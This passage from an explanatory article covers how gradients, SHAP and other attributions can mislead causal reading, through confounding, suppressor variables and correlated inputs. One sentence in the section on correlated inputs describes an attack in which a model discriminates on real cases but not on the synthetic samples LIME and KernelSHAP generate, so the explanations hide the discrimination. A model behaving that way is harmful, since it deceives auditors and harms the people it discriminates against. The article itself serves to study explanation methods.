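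Another method in the comparison produced readable rules, including one that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than the general population.

The researchers reasoned that the networks must have learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for example by removing asthmatic patients from the training data, but they could not tell what other patterns of this kind the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received more aggressive care. The project therefore used logistic regression. Its weight for asthma was also negative, but someone could see it and change it by hand.

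Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate readable model on 14,199 patients from the same project, 11% of whom had died. The model adds up a separate curve for each input, plus terms for a few pairs of inputs. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these patients also received earlier and more intensive care.

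The patients received intensive care because of their asthma, so the case is closer to mediation through a variable that the model lacks, although Caruana and colleagues speak of confounding care with death. Suppose that asthma itself adds 1 to the log-odds of death and that the intensive care it leads to subtracts 2. A model without an input for care fits −1 for asthma, which is correct as long as hospitals keep treating asthmatic patients this way. If a hospital used the model to send them home, the effect would become +1. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract on the same case, also states that asthmatics have less risk only if doctors treat them quickly and aggressively.

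Deleting the asthma input might not have removed the problem. The data also include wheezing, so a network could have learned part of the same pattern from wheezing.

### Suppression

An input can have a large gradient even if it has no relation at all to the outcome. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain this with two channels of a brain recording:

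x₁ = signal + noise

x₂ = noise

The signal might be the brain's response to an experiment, and the noise might be the patient's heartbeat, which both channels pick up. Subtracting the channels recovers the signal exactly, so the best linear model is x₁ − x₂ and its gradient is (1, −1). Channel x₂ contains no signal, but its weight is as large in magnitude as that of x₁. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor because the model uses it to cancel noise.

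The negative sign makes sense as a description of the model. If two moments have the same reading on the first channel, the one with the stronger heartbeat contains less signal. But strengthening the heartbeat raises both channels by the same amount without lowering the signal, so the prediction changes by 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0.

A suppressor can also have the largest weight in the model, with a positive sign. In a second example from the same paper, two classes differ in their average on the first channel but not on the second, and the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. The best classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. The second channel's correlation with the class is 0.04, compared with 0.83 for the first channel and 0.92 for the weighted combination.

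Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who used classifier weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue. In the heartbeat example, the two nonzero weights show only that at least one of the channels contains the signal.

### Signs after the sigmoid

The examples give these changes in the unsquashed score per unit of the input. The intervening example in the last row gives the change in the signal itself.

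| Input | Editing (gradient) | Comparing | Intervening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment, severity not in the model | +0.5 | +0.5 | −1 |
| Treatment, severity in the model | −1 | +0.5 | −1 |
| Evening classes | −0.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Heartbeat channel | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient matches the effect of intervening in only one row, and nothing in the gradient itself marks that row out.

Converting the score to a probability with a sigmoid doesn't correct any of these signs, because the sigmoid preserves the signs of both the gradient and the true effect.

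In practice, an analyst sees only which patients died, not their log-odds, and would fit a logistic regression. With treatment as the only input, its coefficient would be about 0.3, which is still positive but smaller than 0.5 because the unrecorded severity leaves much of the outcome unexplained. A softmax over three or more classes can reverse a gradient's sign, but this would correct a causal error only by coincidence.

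### Correcting for suppressors

Haufe and colleagues propose replacing the weights of a linear model with an activation pattern, which measures how each input varies together with the model's output. For a model with one output, the entry for input j is

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, f(x)) / Var(f(x))

In the heartbeat example, the second channel's entry is zero because the output is pure signal and the heartbeat is unrelated to it. In the second example, the pattern is proportional to (1, 0), although the weights are proportional to (1, 2).

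Brain researchers use this correction routinely. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* applies it to a model that predicts behaviour from connections between brain regions. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* also applies it, but reports only absolute values. According to that paper, the sign of a pattern can still depend on the class labels, on correlations between sources and on regularization, a penalty that keeps weights small during training.

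An activation pattern describes how an input varies with the output across observed cases, so it can be wrong about the effect of changing that input. For the treatment model with severity included, the covariance between t and the output 3s − t is 3 − 2 = +1, so the pattern gives treatment a positive sign, while the gradient of −1 was correct. Using the pattern to remove the heartbeat's misleading weight would therefore also make the treatment look harmful.

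In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) later tested whether other explanation methods also assign importance to suppressors. They propose that an input can count as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. They built a dataset in which they knew all the associations and tried a range of methods on it, including LIME, SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation. Most could not distinguish important inputs from suppressors.

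Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, then derived exact formulas for a classifier with two inputs. Up to a common factor, its gradient is

(1, −c·s₁/s₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise in the two inputs and c is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.8 and twice as much noise in the first input as in the second, the suppressor's weight is −1.6, larger in size than the weight of the informative input. Partial dependence plots and permutation importance, which measures how much worse a model predicts after one shuffles an input's values, also credit the suppressor. The activation pattern does not. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) extends this kind of test to nonlinear problems, with images that contain Tetris-like shapes at known positions on three kinds of background noise.

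These results are consistent with the gradient describing the model correctly. The classifier relies on the heartbeat channel and would predict worse without it. Wilming and colleagues judge explanations by whether they reflect associations in the data, and a method that describes what happens when one edits an input will often fail that test. An explanation can also pass the test without being causal. In the confounding example, a positive score for treatment would pass because treatment is associated with death.

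### Inputs that cannot move alone

When inputs are correlated, changing one while holding the others fixed may produce a case that could not exist. The pneumonia data contain an input for each of several diseases and another for the number of diseases a patient has. If asthma counts toward that number, changing asthma from 0 to 1 without changing the number produces an inconsistent patient record.

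If two inputs always change together in the training data, as income recorded in two currencies would, the data don't determine how a model responds when only one of them changes. Even the sign of the response may be arbitrary. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are equal in every training example. The functions x₁, 3x₁ − 2x₂ and 2x₂ − x₁ then make identical predictions on the data, but their slopes in x₁ are 1, 3 and −1. All three rise by 1 when both inputs rise by 1. For strongly correlated inputs, the slope for a joint change that occurs in the data is therefore more trustworthy than the separate slopes.

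Methods that change inputs by larger amounts produce cases less like the training data, and Sarpong and Commey describe an attack that exploits this. Someone can train a model that discriminates on real cases but not on the artificial ones that LIME and KernelSHAP generate, so the explanations hide the discrimination.

One response is to let the other inputs change as they usually do in the data. Janzing and colleagues object to this with a model whose output is x₁. Its two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are always equal, and both are 0 half the time and 1 the other half. Learning that x₂ = 1 raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, because x₁ must also be 1. The version of SHAP that averages over the missing inputs' usual values, given the known inputs, therefore assigns x₂ a contribution of 0.25, although the model ignores it. If x₂ is instead set by hand and x₁ keeps its ordinary distribution, the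 contribution is zero. They therefore recommend breaking the correlations, which means running the model on impossible cases such as x₁ = 0 with x₂ = 1.

Evaluating a model at unrealistic inputs is harmless when the formula is known, but for a trained network it may mean relying on arbitrary behaviour. Sarpong and Commey favour restricting changes to realistic inputs, and note that this usually takes a second model whose validity needs checking. Neither approach gives the effect of an intervention. In the treatment model 3s − t, where s is severity and t is treatment, a realistic one-unit increase in treatment comes with a 0.5 increase in severity, so the output rises by 3 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.5. The calculation stays within the data, but the sign is wrong for a doctor deciding whether to treat.

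### How people read attributions

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied what people infer from explanations that lack the information they want. They trained a network to score applications for a higher credit limit from six inputs, then showed nine people three kinds of explanation for a single applicant, including a chart of SHAP contributions. The participants generally read correctly what an explanation contained. When they wanted information it lacked, they often made up a plausible assumption about how the explanation worked and drew a conclusion from that.

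The sign of a feature's contribution doesn't show whether raising or lowering the feature would improve the result. For example, a user may correctly see which features contributed most, then wrongly infer that raising one with a negative contribution would help.

Further explanations, through a dashboard or a chatbot, did not reliably correct the participants' mistakes. Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that first states why the current explanation cannot support the inference and then provides one that can. In an online study with 316 participants, it significantly helped people recognise unsupported conclusions.

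The mistake in this example is about how the model would respond to a change, so it is only indirect evidence that people treat attributions as causes in the world. For a credit applicant, the model's response and the real-world outcome are closer than usual, because the outcome that matters is the model's own decision. Even so, an applicant who pays off a debt changes several inputs at once, and the gradient for one input doesn't account for changes in the others. Sarpong and Commey found causal claims in published papers, which is more direct evidence and shows that researchers misread attributions too. Their survey does not measure how common such claims are.

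### When a causal reading is justified

A gradient can sometimes be read as a causal effect, given assumptions about how the data arose. Zhao and Hastie start from the observation that a partial dependence plot uses the same formula as Pearl's back-door adjustment, a way of calculating causal effects from data without an experiment:

E[Y | do(X = v)] = average over the values c of C of E[Y | X = v, C = c]

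Here Y is the outcome, X the input of interest and C the other variables. If the model f equals the expected outcome given all its inputs, the right-hand side is the average prediction when X is set to v in every case, which is the height of the partial dependence plot at v. The plot's slope at v is the average gradient with respect to X when X is set to v in every case.

The adjustment gives the causal effect if C meets two conditions:

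- No variable in C is a consequence of X. The model of evening classes violates this, because attending a class leads to practice papers.
- C blocks every back-door path, meaning every chain of causal links between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X. The model with treatment alone violates this, because severity affects both treatment and death.

Including every variable recorded before X is not a safe way to meet the second condition. Suppose a scholarship goes to students who are either poor or talented. Among the winners, the richer students are more likely to be talented, since they did not win by being poor. If richer students also study longer, study time and talent will be correlated among the winners, even if they are unrelated among students in general. In a model that includes the scholarship but not talent or wealth, the gradient for study time would then include some of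 the effect of talent. The scholarship is a collider, a variable with two causes that become associated when one holds it fixed. The first channel in the heartbeat example is also a collider, which is why the unrelated second channel received a weight.

If both conditions hold and the model's slopes are accurate, the gradient for a single case also has a causal meaning. It is the average effect of a small change in X among people with the same values of all the other inputs. The effect on the particular person may differ, because people with identical records can respond differently.

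The model's slopes must also be accurate, and good predictions don't guarantee that. The network that forecast the Lorenz-63 system predicted well but had the wrong slopes. Zhao and Hastie trained three kinds of model on data from 398 cars to predict fuel economy. In all three, acceleration had only a small effect once the other inputs were held fixed, but the trend differed between models. When an effect is that small, its sign may depend on the choice of algorithm.

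Knowing how the data arose can make the conditions plausible. Zhao and Hastie used data on 39,797 news articles to estimate how the emotional tone of a title affects how often people share the article. Editors usually settle the title near the end of the publication process, so the other inputs are unlikely to be consequences of it. Tone made a difference of up to 30% in a plain comparison, but no more than 10% after adjustment for the other inputs. The adjusted figure is causal only if the data include every common cause of tone and sharing, which cannot be confirmed from the data.

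In the Boston data they also examined air pollution, assuming that it doesn't affect any of the other inputs. House prices barely changed as pollution rose to a certain level, then dropped. They leave open whether pollution or something not recorded in the data caused the drop.

### Experiments and causal models

An experiment can replace some of these assumptions. If a hospital assigned treatment at random, t would no longer depend on severity, and the covariance between s and t would be zero. The slope from a model with treatment alone would then be

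(3 × 0 − Var(t)) / Var(t) = −1

which is the true effect, even though severity is still missing from the records. A model trained on such data would therefore have a gradient in t with a causal reading, as long as it included no consequences of t among its inputs. The gradients for the other inputs would gain nothing, because nobody assigned those at random.

Zhao and Hastie recommend using partial dependence plots to suggest causal hypotheses, then testing them with a randomised experiment or a carefully designed observational study. Experiments are not always possible, and Caruana and colleagues note that randomising patients' care just to collect better training data is usually unethical. Scientists with a trusted simulator can intervene on that instead, as Hui and colleagues did for El Niño. In other fields the evidence may come from earlier research, such as the laboratory findings that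 matched most of the gradient signs for mutagens.

Several recent proposals build causal effects into the explanation. Gao and Zhao (2025), in *Counterfactual explanability of black-box prediction models*, argue that most existing tools are associational and propose a measure based on what would have happened under other input values. They drew inspiration from how twin studies estimate heritability.

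*FADO* (2026) tries to learn causal effects from tables of data. It simulates many datasets from known causal processes, calculates how much intervening on each feature would change the average outcome, and trains a transformer to predict these effects from the table alone. The user receives a ranking of features to intervene on, rather than a ranking of features a model relies on.

The simulated processes replace the causal assumptions that an analyst would otherwise state. In the confounding example, a world where treatment helps and a world where it harms can produce identical data on treatment and death. Given the same data, a trained network must give the same answer in both worlds, and that answer depends on how often each kind of world appeared in its training simulations.
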